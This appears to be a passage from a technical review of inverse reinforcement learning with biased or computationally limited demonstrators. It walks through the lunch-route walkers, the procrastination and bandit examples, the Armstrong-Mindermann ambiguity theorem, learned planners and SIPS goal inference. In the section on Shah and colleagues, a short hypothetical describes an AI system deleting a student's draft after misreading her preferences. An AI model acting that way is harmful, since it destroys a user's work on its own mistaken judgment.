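Alice is naive. From her starting point, the nearest donut shop is worth $9/9=1$ and the café is worth $20/15\approx1.33$, so she sets off for the café. Four steps later, the second donut shop is one step away and worth $9/3=3$, while the café is three steps away and worth $20/7\approx2.86$. She therefore gets a donut at the second shop, which was further from her starting point than the nearest one.

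Beth is sophisticated and has the same preferences and $k$. She foresees that the direct route would end in a donut, which is worth $9/11\approx0.82$ from where she starts. The nearest donut shop is worth 1 and the detour to the café $20/19\approx1.05$, so she takes the detour. Two steps later, where the detour leaves the direct route, she still prefers it (1.33 against 1.29 for the donut), and she reaches the café.

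An analyst sees only the route. For each route, the table gives the café values, as multiples of a donut's value, that would explain it if the walker makes no random mistakes. The discounting walkers have $k=2$, and the walker who doesn't discount takes the shorter way to the same food.

| Route taken | No discounting | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps to the nearest donut shop | below 1 | below 1.67 | below 2.14 |
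| 5 steps to the second donut shop | none | 1.67 to 2.33 | none |
| 7 steps directly to the café | above 1 | above 2.33 | above 2.33 |
| 9 steps to the café by the detour | none | none | 2.14 to 2.33 |

The top row shows how much the conclusion depends on the planner. A walker who goes straight to the nearest donut shop prefers donuts if they don't discount. A sophisticated walker may like the café twice as much but still stop there, because they know they would never get past the second donut shop and don't think the detour is worth the wait. In the second row, only a naive walker who prefers the café would go to the more distant donut shop on purpose. With their full model, Evans and colleagues also conclude that either this walker's choices are very noisy or the walker is naive and values the café slightly more than a donut.

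The detour also passes the closed noodle shop from the earlier example, and it suggests the walker likes noodles only if the walker thought the shop was open. Evans and colleagues' posterior includes such alternative explanations and shows which preferences go with which beliefs. Researchers have since studied, in theory, how much even unlimited data can reveal about people who discount non-exponentially.

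The method treats the undiscounted value as what the person really wants, so it counts Alice's donut as a failure to get what she wanted. Someone who thinks a person's real preferences are the ones she has at the moment of choice would say that Alice got the lunch she preferred. We can't tell from her route which view is right.

### Asking people what the walker wanted

The walkers in these examples are fictional, so nobody could check the inferred preferences against the true ones. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with those of human judges, assuming that people are good at working out one another's preferences in familiar situations.

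In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and had already seen two episodes in which the walker seemed to prefer the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, all taken from a pilot study in which people described the same routes in their own words. Giving in to temptation got the highest average rating for Alice's route and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's, ahead of alternatives such as wanting variety or liking a long walk. The earlier episodes made a preference for donuts harder to believe, so this result shows that people find temptation plausible when they already know what someone likes, but not that they would infer both the preference and the temptation from one route.

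In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes, and the walker might be mistaken about which restaurants were open. Thirty-one people explained the naive route in their own words and 40 explained the sophisticated one. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how common each kind of explanation was with how well it fitted the route under the model. For both routes, the three most common explanations were also the three that fitted best, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation on both measures. This may be because temptation explains the detour only if the café is worth between 2.14 and 2.33 donuts (see the table above), and few combinations of tastes meet that condition. Agreement on the top three is a weak test of the model, though, because there were so few categories.

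In the third experiment, fifty people were asked directly about the walker's preferences after seeing the same walker choose donuts in two episodes and take the detour to the café in a third. Although the walker chose donuts more often, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. The model gave this a probability of 0.59, and a higher one when the prior made very noisy choices less likely. A version without time inconsistency favoured donuts. It could explain the trip to the café only as noise, so its predictions about what the walker would do next were vague.

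The match between 54% and 0.59 is uncertain because the sample was small. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points for the human figure at 95% confidence, but 50 people giving one answer each would normally have a margin of about 14. The result is compatible with an even split or a modest majority for donuts. It is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, since many participants took the less frequent choice to be the preferred one. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work. If onlookers overestimate how often people give in to temptation, a model that agrees with them will make the same mistake.

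### Waiting until the last day

In a companion workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), Evans and colleagues applied the method to other flaws. In their procrastination example, a person promises to comment on a friend's paper and never does, although the promise carries a small daily penalty. Without random errors, an optimal planner would either do the work promptly or never promise. An analyst who assumes optimal planning therefore infers that the person's choices are very noisy and that they care little about helping. If the analyst allows for naive discounting, the inferred value of helping is higher but still low.

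The online book has a version in which the person does the work on the last possible day. Working has a utility of $-1$, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the eventual reward. Suppose the reward is 4 and $k=2$. To a naive planner, working today is worth $-1+4/3\approx0.33$, and working tomorrow looks better, at $-1/3+3.9/5\approx0.45$. Waiting continues to look better every day until the last, when the reward has fallen to 3.2. Working is then worth $-1+3.2/3\approx0.07$, which is still better than never working, so the person does it. Without discounting, they would have done it on the first day.

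The book compares an analyst's estimates under two models, one that assumes optimal planning with random errors and one that also allows for naive discounting. With two days left and no work done, the first model gives a probability of 0.005 that the person will finish at the last minute, because it implies that they hardly care about the task. The second gives about 0.2, which is still fairly low because it also allows for people who don't discount and people who discount so steeply that they never do the work. When the person does finish, an analyst using the first model has to abandon the estimate that they hardly cared and conclude that they valued the task highly all along but acted almost at random.

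### Planners that run out of steps or samples

Hyperbolic discounting is a bias, not a limit on computation, because avoiding it takes no extra computation. The workshop paper and the book also include agents with limited computation.

One example in the workshop paper is a hiker who chooses between a spectacular tall peak and a safer short one. The hiker knows the probability of a disaster on the tall peak, but estimates the value of each climb by imagining a limited number of outcomes. If the probability is 1% and the hiker imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them ends in disaster. Suppose a disaster would reduce the value of a climb by 1,000. A planner who calculated exactly would choose the tall peak only if its value without a disaster were at least about 10 higher than the short one's, but this hiker will usually choose it even if it is only slightly better.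 An analyst who assumes exact calculation would therefore overestimate how much the hiker likes the view.

The book's "reward-myopic" agent has a limited planning depth, $C_g$. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if everything ended in $C_g$ steps. Like the naive discounter, it keeps revising its plans and has a false picture of its future self, but it saves computation by looking only a few steps ahead. The agent fails on tasks such as climbing a mountain, where each step is more tiring than the last and the reward comes at the top.

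The "update-myopic" agent counts all future rewards, but assumes that it will stop learning from what it sees after $C_m$ steps. Suppose that restaurant A has a known quality of 3. Further away are two restaurants, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It could find out by looking through the windows, so the trip is worth 5 minus the effort of walking. But if the windows are more than $C_m$ steps away, the agent plans as if it would have to choose blindly. It therefore expects an average quality of 2.5 and goes to A. An analyst who did not know about this limit might conclude that the agent strongly disliked walking.

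In some problems this limit makes almost no difference. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs it does not fully know, and it can learn about any option at any time by trying it. An agent with $C_m=1$ does about as well as an optimal one in the book's examples, and the book cites a study in which the same limit fits human choices well. To detect the limit, an analyst would have to watch people in situations where useful information is several steps away.

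### Chocolate and champagne

Limited planning depth matters in bandit problems, and the book uses a two-box example to show how it distorts inferred preferences. One box always contains chocolate. The other contains either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent gives champagne a probability of 0.3. The analyst knows the agent's belief, sees the agent choose chocolate, and wants to know why.

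Let chocolate be worth 10 and champagne $w$, and suppose there are ten choices to make. Choosing chocolate every time is worth 100. If the agent tries the other box first, it gets champagne ten times with probability 0.3, and otherwise loses one turn and has chocolate for the remaining nine. That is worth

$$0.3\times10w+0.7\times90=3w+63,$$

which is more than 100 if $w$ is above about 12.3. An analyst who assumes full planning depth therefore concludes that champagne is worth less than 12.3 to this agent. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares 10 with $0.3w$, and won't try the other box unless champagne is worth more than 33. It could like champagne three times as much as chocolate and never find out whether there was any.

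The book's own calculation instead fixes the value of champagne at 20 and infers the value of chocolate. The possible values are 25 and the whole numbers from 0 to 19, all equally likely, so the average before any observation is 10.2. With two choices to make, an agent with full depth prefers chocolate only if it is worth more than 9.2. With ten choices, the threshold rises to 16.2 because the agent could benefit from a discovery for longer. If choices are free of noise, seeing the agent pick chocolate raises the average to 15.5 in the first case and 19.8 in the second.

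The alternative model allows depths from 1 to 10 and gives a depth of 1 a prior probability of 0.4. Its averages are 14.6 and 15.0. As the number of choices grows, a taste for chocolate becomes a less plausible explanation for the lack of exploration, so the probability of a depth of 1 rises from 47% to 54%. The analyst who assumed full depth treats the longer horizon as stronger evidence of a preference, even though the horizon's length has no effect on the choice of an agent that looks one step ahead.

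### The cost of writing and running the programs

These examples are small because the method takes a lot of computation. The book's procrastination program covers eight rewards, five noise levels and five discount rates, which makes 200 possible people, and it must compute a plan for each. Every further unknown multiplies that number, and even one plan can take a long time to compute. Storing and reusing intermediate results keeps this manageable if the agent knows the state of the world. Otherwise, the time needed for an exact solution can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

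This is a particular problem for inferring bounds. To test fairly whether a person has no limit, an analyst has to compute what an unlimited planner would do. That computation is hardest, for the analyst's computer as well as for the person, in the situations where people's limits matter most.

Someone also has to think of each flaw and write it into the program, because a posterior can only divide probability among the flaws on the list. Suppose an analyst knows that chocolate is worth 10 to the agent and champagne 20, and allows for false beliefs but not for a short look-ahead. If the agent ignores the second box with ten choices to go, the analyst will conclude that it thought the chance of champagne was below 9%. In fact, the agent thought the chance was 30% but looked only one step ahead. Nearly a decade later, *More Than Irrational* still specifies its users' limited memory as an explicit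 process, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data.

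## 2017 to 2019: can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they plan?

If an analyst could learn the planner from data, they would not have to think of every flaw in advance. But behaviour may not be enough to identify a planner, however much of it the analyst records. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

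The table already predicts the person perfectly, so a more accurate model of their behaviour can't help. The table is all an analyst needs to copy an expert driver. But someone who wants to design a city better than human planners do has to decide which of the planners' choices to keep and which to treat as mistakes. The model of mistakes determines which are which, so Christiano calls it "the main affair". He accepts that a simple error model is about right in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational.

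### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this worry as a theorem. One of their examples is a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

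The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose there are ten states and two actions, which gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ deterministic policies, and the analyst is considering two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are $1{,}024^2$ possible planners, or about a million. Exactly 1,024 planners produce the observed policy from $R_1$, and exactly 1,024 produce it from $R_2$, whichever policy it is. An analyst who starts with all planners equally probable therefore ends with the same probabilities for $R_1$ and $R_2$ as before. More observations can't change this, because the calculation already assumes the analyst knows what the person does in every state.

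This ignorance can lead a helper to choose badly. Suppose a helper has to press one of two buttons for someone, and knows only that one is worth 1 to that person and the other $-1$. Pressing the wrong one loses 2 compared with pressing the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no rule can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

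### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object, and describe three absurd explanations that are very simple by this measure:

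- The indifferent planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi$ pays 1 for whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 for any other, so the person is always doing exactly what they like.
- The anti-rational planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is $-R_\pi$. The person hates everything they do and does it for that reason.

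Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour yield $\pi$ when combined, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Given a program for $\pi$, a few extra lines produce any of these three pairs, so all three are always close to the minimum length. In a talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available.

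The true explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. If planner $p$ and reward $R$ produce the behaviour, let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then applies $p$. Combining $-p$ with $-R$ gives the same policy, because the two minus signs cancel. A program that outputs one pair needs only a small addition to output the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that describing someone's real biases takes a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that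 philosophers and economists have looked without success for a simple way to separate wants from errors.

These arguments show that the true pair is complicated and hard to find, but a person's behaviour is complicated too. If the shortest program for that behaviour happens to combine the person's real goals with their real way of planning, the true pair is as simple as any other. Small differences in length could then matter a lot, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A difference of 20 bits favours the shorter explanation by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat small differences as ties because the choice of programming language can alter them. That is reasonable, but it means they have shown only that simplicity is an unreliable guide, not that it always favours the wrong answer.

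Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the other half.

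Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any successful method needs beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### What a limit on planning depth rules out

One such assumption is that people differ only in how far ahead they look. Let $p_h$ be the planner that takes the action with the highest total reward over the next $h$ steps, where $h$ can be any whole number or infinite.

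This family excludes the anti-rational planner. If someone can have tea or coffee in one step, nothing else depends on the choice, and they take tea, then every $p_h$ implies that they prefer tea. The family also excludes the indifferent planner, because each $p_h$ responds to the reward it receives. A reward of zero everywhere still fits any behaviour if the planner can break ties arbitrarily, unless the analyst requires the person's actions to be strictly better than the alternatives. These exclusions also depend on knowing what the person believes. The poker player is perfectly rational under either of her two possible rewards, given suitable beliefs about her opponent's cards.

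The greedy planner is still in the family, because it is simply $p_1$. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, define

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A planner of depth one compares only the immediate rewards $R_\pi(s,a)$. The reward is 1 for the action $\pi(s)$ and 0 for every other action, so the planner takes $\pi(s)$ in every state. Randomness in the person's choices doesn't help separate what they want from how they plan. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, a one-step Boltzmann planner with reward $\tfrac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ reproduces it exactly.

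$R_\pi$ explains the behaviour at every depth, because following $\pi$ for $h$ steps earns $h$, while departing from it even once earns at most $h-1$. An analyst who accepts $R_\pi$ can therefore learn nothing about depth from the behaviour.

The following example shows why this matters. A climber is three steps below a summit. Each step up costs 1 in effort, reaching the summit earns 10, and she can go home at any point for 0. She climbs to the top, for a total of 7. If she had looked only one or two steps ahead, she would have seen nothing but effort and gone home. An analyst who sees the climb and does not know her reward could explain it in any of these ways:

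| Rewards for the three steps up | Rewards for going home instead | Depths that explain the climb |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 or more |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | any |
| 0, 0, 0 | −7, −8, −9 | any |

The top row shows the true reward. The middle row shows $R_\pi$, which reverses the sign of the reward for the first two steps and so treats effort as a pleasure. Analysts who believed $R_\pi$ might think a cable car would spoil her day, although it would spare her effort that she dislikes.

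The bottom row describes someone who doesn't mind climbing but hates giving up, especially near the top. It comes from potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. For a planner with unlimited computation, these additions cancel along any route and leave behaviour unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in the reward when the demonstrator is a standard Boltzmann planner and the analyst knows the discount factor and how the world responds to actions.

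The additions don't cancel for a planner with limited depth, because the last one remains, at the furthest state the planner considers. If $\Phi(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from $s$, a one-step planner with the shaped reward behaves exactly like a perfect planner with the original one. The climber's values at the three points are 7, 8 and 9, which gives the bottom row. A planner that looks far ahead and a short-sighted one that is rewarded for progress can therefore behave the same way. Kim and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward in their model contains no shaping.

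### Assumptions that remove the one-step explanation

$R_\pi$ needs a separate number for each action in each state. An analyst can rule it out by assuming that the reward depends on only a few features. If the climber cares only about reaching summits, a one-step planner at the bottom has no reason to move, and only depths of three or more explain the climb. But if the analyst also includes a feature for liking or disliking uphill steps, a single positive weight on it means that a one-step planner who enjoys the effort can explain the climb again.

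Observing the person in several environments also helps if the reward stays the same. Suppose a landslide closes the last stretch of the path and the climber knows about it. With her true reward and a depth of at least three, she doesn't set off. A one-step planner with $R_\pi$ considers only the reward for the current action, so it sets off as before. If she stays at home, the analyst can therefore reject the one-step planner with $R_\pi$ as an explanation. More generally, if a change that is only noticeable $k$ steps away affects what someone does now, and the rewards have stayed the same, that person looks at least $k$ steps ahead or has some other estimate of what lies there.

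This seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue that watching someone in more environments need not separate the planner from the reward. The difference is the assumption that the reward stays the same across environments. Without that assumption, an analyst could treat "at the bottom with the path closed" as a new state with its own reward for staying at home, and $R_\pi$ would fit again. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a sufficiently varied set of environments removes most of the ordinary ambiguity about rewards when the demonstrator is optimal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses multiple tasks in this way to find a reward that generalises to new ones.

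Another useful assumption is that people with different limits share one reward. Suppose two people start at the bottom of the mountain, and one climbs while the other goes home. Under the climber's $R_\pi$, climbing is strictly better at every planning depth, so both people would have climbed, and the analyst can reject $R_\pi$. The true reward can explain the difference, because the person who went home may have looked only one or two steps ahead. If the two people could have different rewards, the analyst could not reject $R_\pi$ this way, because the climber might simply like climbing.

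More plausibly, one person keeps the same reward but plans further ahead on some occasions than on others. Kim and colleagues support this assumption with an experiment by Keramati and colleagues (2016), in which people made choices in three stages. A weighted combination of strategies with different planning depths but the same reward fitted their choices better than any single strategy.

Similar reasoning can apply to differences other than depth. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts with different discount factors or environments determine a reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) examines what several demonstrators can reveal when none is optimal.

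### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn how an agent plans without being given a list of possible biases. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An analyst who considered steep discounting as the only possible bias might instead conclude that the student enjoyed writing late into the night, and an AI system that believed this might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

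Their network is a differentiable planner, meaning its output changes smoothly with its inputs and settings. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each action on every square. It imitates value iteration, a standard planning method. In each pass, it scores the moves from each square using nearby rewards and current values, then keeps the best score as that square's new value. After ten passes, it chooses actions. It learns the scoring weights from examples.

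The researchers can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network's weights until its actions match the demonstrator's, which trains it to plan as the demonstrator does. They can also hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards to infer what a demonstrator who plans that way must want.

Since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both without assumptions, Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because a planner that minimises the opposite reward would also behave consistently across tasks. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

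- The analyst knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

The demonstrators were all simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares had a positive or negative reward and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased. The naive and sophisticated ones discounted hyperbolically, like the walkers in the lunch example. The overconfident one overestimated the probability of each move's most likely outcome, and the underconfident one underestimated it. The myopic one planned over a short horizon, which was how the researchers modelled limited computation.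 Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule.

For each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages of their results, split by whether the demonstrator was noisy:

| Planner used for inference | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
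| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann rule | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network trained from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation, assuming optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of their advantage came from recognising whether the demonstrator was noisy. Learning the planner did hardly any better than assuming optimality when there was no noise, and starting from near-optimality did about as well as assuming the Boltzmann rule when there was.

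Known rewards made a larger difference for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. The method that used known rewards earned 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption. This is good evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias that nobody has described to it, if it sees enough examples in which the goal is known.

The results for the myopic demonstrator are less encouraging. Without noise, assuming optimality earned 82.8%, while the two learning methods earned 81.0% and 82.6%. With noise, training on known rewards earned 95.6%, compared with 90.8% for the Boltzmann assumption. Noise made the reward easier to infer, perhaps because a noisy agent gives some indication of a nearby reward's size by how reliably it moves towards it. Without noise, a short-sighted agent reveals little about which of two distant rewards is larger, because it never has both in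 view.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helped much less than using an approximate network hurt. When the demonstrator was optimal, exact calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. This conclusion fits the results for demonstrators without noise, where the exact method was clearly best even when they were biased, but not those for noisy demonstrators, where exact planning with the wrong assumption about noise did far worse than either learning method. A fairer comparison would also have included exact planning that assumed the right amount of noise.

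The experiment also supports Christiano's point about prediction. When the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start, the resulting model predicted actions in new grids better than every other method, for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% with the near-optimal start. But the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Choosing the method with the best predictions would have meant choosing one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

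All of this depends on a demonstrator that plans the same way across thousands of tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. They did not test the method on people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on examples with known rewards, but trains a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. It treats actions as signs of a goal rather than as attempts to achieve it. This avoids the errors of an approximate planner, but the analyst still has to know the goals of the people who provide the examples.

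### A few planners or a great many

Inferring a bound is a form of joint inference of biases and preferences, but with a much smaller set of planners. The earlier case with ten states and two reward functions had about a million planners, while an analyst who assumes a planning depth between one and ten has only ten to consider. Both approaches face the same basic ambiguity, but with fewer planners the analyst usually needs less data to choose among them.

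Suppose an analyst knows what summits and effort are worth to the climber, and sees her set off for a summit four steps away but not for one five steps away. If both climbs are worthwhile and she makes no random mistakes, these two observations show that she plans four steps ahead. Shah and colleagues trained their network on 7,000 complete policies with known rewards. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network also had to learn how to plan, but that extra learning is one consequence of making so few assumptions.

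Inferring preferences with a small family of planning models fails when the demonstrator's planner isn't in it. Alice, the naive walker in Evans and colleagues' lunch example, valued the café more than twice as much as a donut but gave in to temptation on the way. Suppose an analyst models her route using only planning depth, assuming that she doesn't discount or mind walking. Under this model, she must look at least five steps ahead to head for the second donut shop on purpose, so she can also see the café when she stops for the donut. The analyst therefore concludes that she prefers donuts. The network trained on known rewards had no information about hyperbolic discounting, yet it earned 91.1% for the naive demonstrator without noise.

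Much of the later work on human error uses even smaller families. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns AI systems trained on people's judgements of their answers, reviews several methods that only fit or vary the inverse temperature $\beta$. Adding detail by hand and learning the planner from data can both reduce misspecification, but Skalse and Abate (2023) argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that neither is likely to eliminate it, except perhaps in narrow domains.

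Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. Kim and colleagues' model is an example, since it restricts planning depth to a short list of values but learns an estimate of the rewards beyond that depth. Learning this estimate can bring back some of the original ambiguity. If the estimate were perfect, looking one step ahead would lead to the same choices as looking ten steps ahead, so we couldn't infer the person's planning depth from any amount of behaviour.

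## From 2020: agents that search a little, act, and search again

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a demonstrator that plans part of the way, follows that plan until it runs out, and then plans again. The amount of search varies at random. The analyst can supply the demonstrator's estimate of what lies beyond the search instead of learning it, and the paper does this with a rule of thumb such as the distance to the goal. The reward-myopic agents of 2015 and 2016 also looked only a few steps ahead, but they counted everything beyond that as zero, so they had no reason to set off towards a distant goal.

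The inference is also narrower than in most IRL. The observer picks from a short list of possible goals, such as the three gems a player might be after, and the reward is 1 for reaching the chosen goal and 0 otherwise. This rules out the reward function $R_\pi$ from the previous section, which rewards people for whatever they do.

### The demonstrator, line by line

The search budget, written $\eta$, is counted in expansions. Expanding a position means working out which positions are one move away from it. The model generates behaviour in five steps:

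1. Draw a goal $g$ from the prior $P(g)$.
2. Draw a budget $\eta\sim\text{NegativeBinomial}(r,q)$. After each expansion the demonstrator carries on with probability $q$ and otherwise feels like stopping. It gives up the $r$-th time it feels like stopping.
3. Search from the current position. Each candidate $s$ has an estimated total cost $f(s,g)=c(s)+h(s,g)$, where $c(s)$ is the cost of getting there and the heuristic $h(s,g)$ is a quick estimate of the distance left. The search expands $s$ next with probability proportional to $e^{-f(s,g)/\kappa}$. When the budget runs out, the path to the last position selected becomes the plan.
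4. Take the next action in the plan.
5. If the plan has ended, or the world is in a state that the plan did not anticipate, go back to step 2 with a new budget. Otherwise go back to step 4.

Step 3 is a noisy version of A\*, a standard search algorithm that always expands the candidate with the lowest $f$. The parameter $\kappa$ sets the amount of noise. Most of the experiments use $r=2$ and $q=0.95$, which gives an average budget of $rq/(1-q)=38$ expansions. About one budget in ten is below 10, and about one in thirty is above 100.

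All the randomness is in the planning. Once the demonstrator has a plan, it follows that plan exactly, so a bad plan produces a series of bad actions that all err in the same direction.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The observer wants the probability of each goal given the observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$. If the world has no chance events, this is

$$P(g\mid o_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(g)\sum_{p}\;\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}P(p_i\mid s_i,p_{i-1},g)\,P(o_{i+1}\mid s_{i+1}),$$

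where $p_i$ is the plan at step $i$ and each state follows from the last state and the planned action. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate it with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which keeps a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle combines a goal with a partial plan that someone pursuing the goal might have made.

SIPS starts by drawing particles from the prior over goals, all with the same weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, every particle moves one step along its plan. If a particle's plan has run out, SIPS draws a new budget and runs the noisy search to extend it. SIPS then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the state its plan predicts. In the experiments, a particle that is one square off in one direction keeps $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%, of the weight of a particle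 that is exactly right. Being wrong about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a door is open, cuts the weight by a factor of 19. The probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight.

Such harsh penalties soon leave a few particles with nearly all the weight. SIPS then resamples, copying the heavy particles and dropping the light ones. Resampling can eliminate the true goal, so an optional rejuvenation step proposes changes to the particles. It either tries a goal close to the demonstrator's latest position or replans from roughly the point where a particle's plan diverged from the behaviour.

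Assuming that the demonstrator plans as it goes saves the observer a lot of computation. Bayesian IRL has to solve the whole problem for every goal before it can interpret any action, whereas SIPS plans only when a particle's plan runs out.

### A key spent on the wrong door

A player holds one key and walks down a corridor. On one side, a red gem lies behind two locked doors, one after the other. Further along, a locked storeroom contains two more keys, and a yellow gem lies in the open. To get the red gem, the player must use the key on the storeroom, take the two keys inside, and come back. Instead, the player unlocks the first door and can never reach the red gem.

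Suppose the observer thought both gems equally likely until then. Take a Boltzmann player with $\beta=2$, for whom the desired gem is worth 3 and a wasted move costs 0.5. Someone who wants the red gem loses 3 by opening the door, so does it with probability $1/(1+e^6)\approx0.0025$. Someone who wants the yellow gem wastes only one move, so does it with probability $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$. The observer's probability for red falls from one half to

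$$\frac{0.0025}{0.0025+0.27}\approx0.009.$$

Assuming a noisier player does not fix this. For any positive $\beta$, opening the door is a worse mistake for a player who wants red than for one who wants yellow, so it always counts as evidence for yellow.

Now suppose the player replans, using a heuristic that measures distance through the maze but ignores doors. The heuristic favors squares behind the first door because they are close to the red gem, while the storeroom is in the wrong direction. Suppose the search needs 60 expansions to find the storeroom route, and otherwise ends behind the first door. With $r=2$ and $q=0.95$, the budget is below 60 about 82% of the time. If a player who wants yellow has a 5% chance of opening the door by accident, seeing the door opened raises the probability that the player wants red to $0.82/(0.82+0.05)\approx0.94$.

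Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the same contrast in a maze with three gems, where the player ignores two keys and uses its only key on the first door to the blue gem. SIPS infers that blue is the goal as the player turns towards that door, and its inference doesn't change after the key is gone. Bayesian IRL rates red most likely for the later part of the episode, because discounting favours goals that are quicker to reach. A third method, plan recognition, compares the shortest plan that includes the player's actions so far with the shortest plan overall, and penalises a goal for each extra step. It assumes that every goal can still be reached. When the key is gone, it returns to equal probabilities for all three gems, even though it had already ruled out red.

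### Accuracy and speed in four domains

The larger experiments covered four kinds of problem. In Taxi, the demonstrator takes a passenger to one of three places. Doors, Keys & Gems is the maze game, with three goals and about 100,000 states. In Block Words, which is about as large, the demonstrator stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers, and the problem has about $10^{30}$ states.

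Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two versions of Bayesian IRL. One sampled states at random, up to 250,000 of them in domains other than Taxi. The other received the recorded behaviour in advance and sampled only the states that appeared in it. It could not run live, but it shows how well the Boltzmann model does when planning is not the obstacle.

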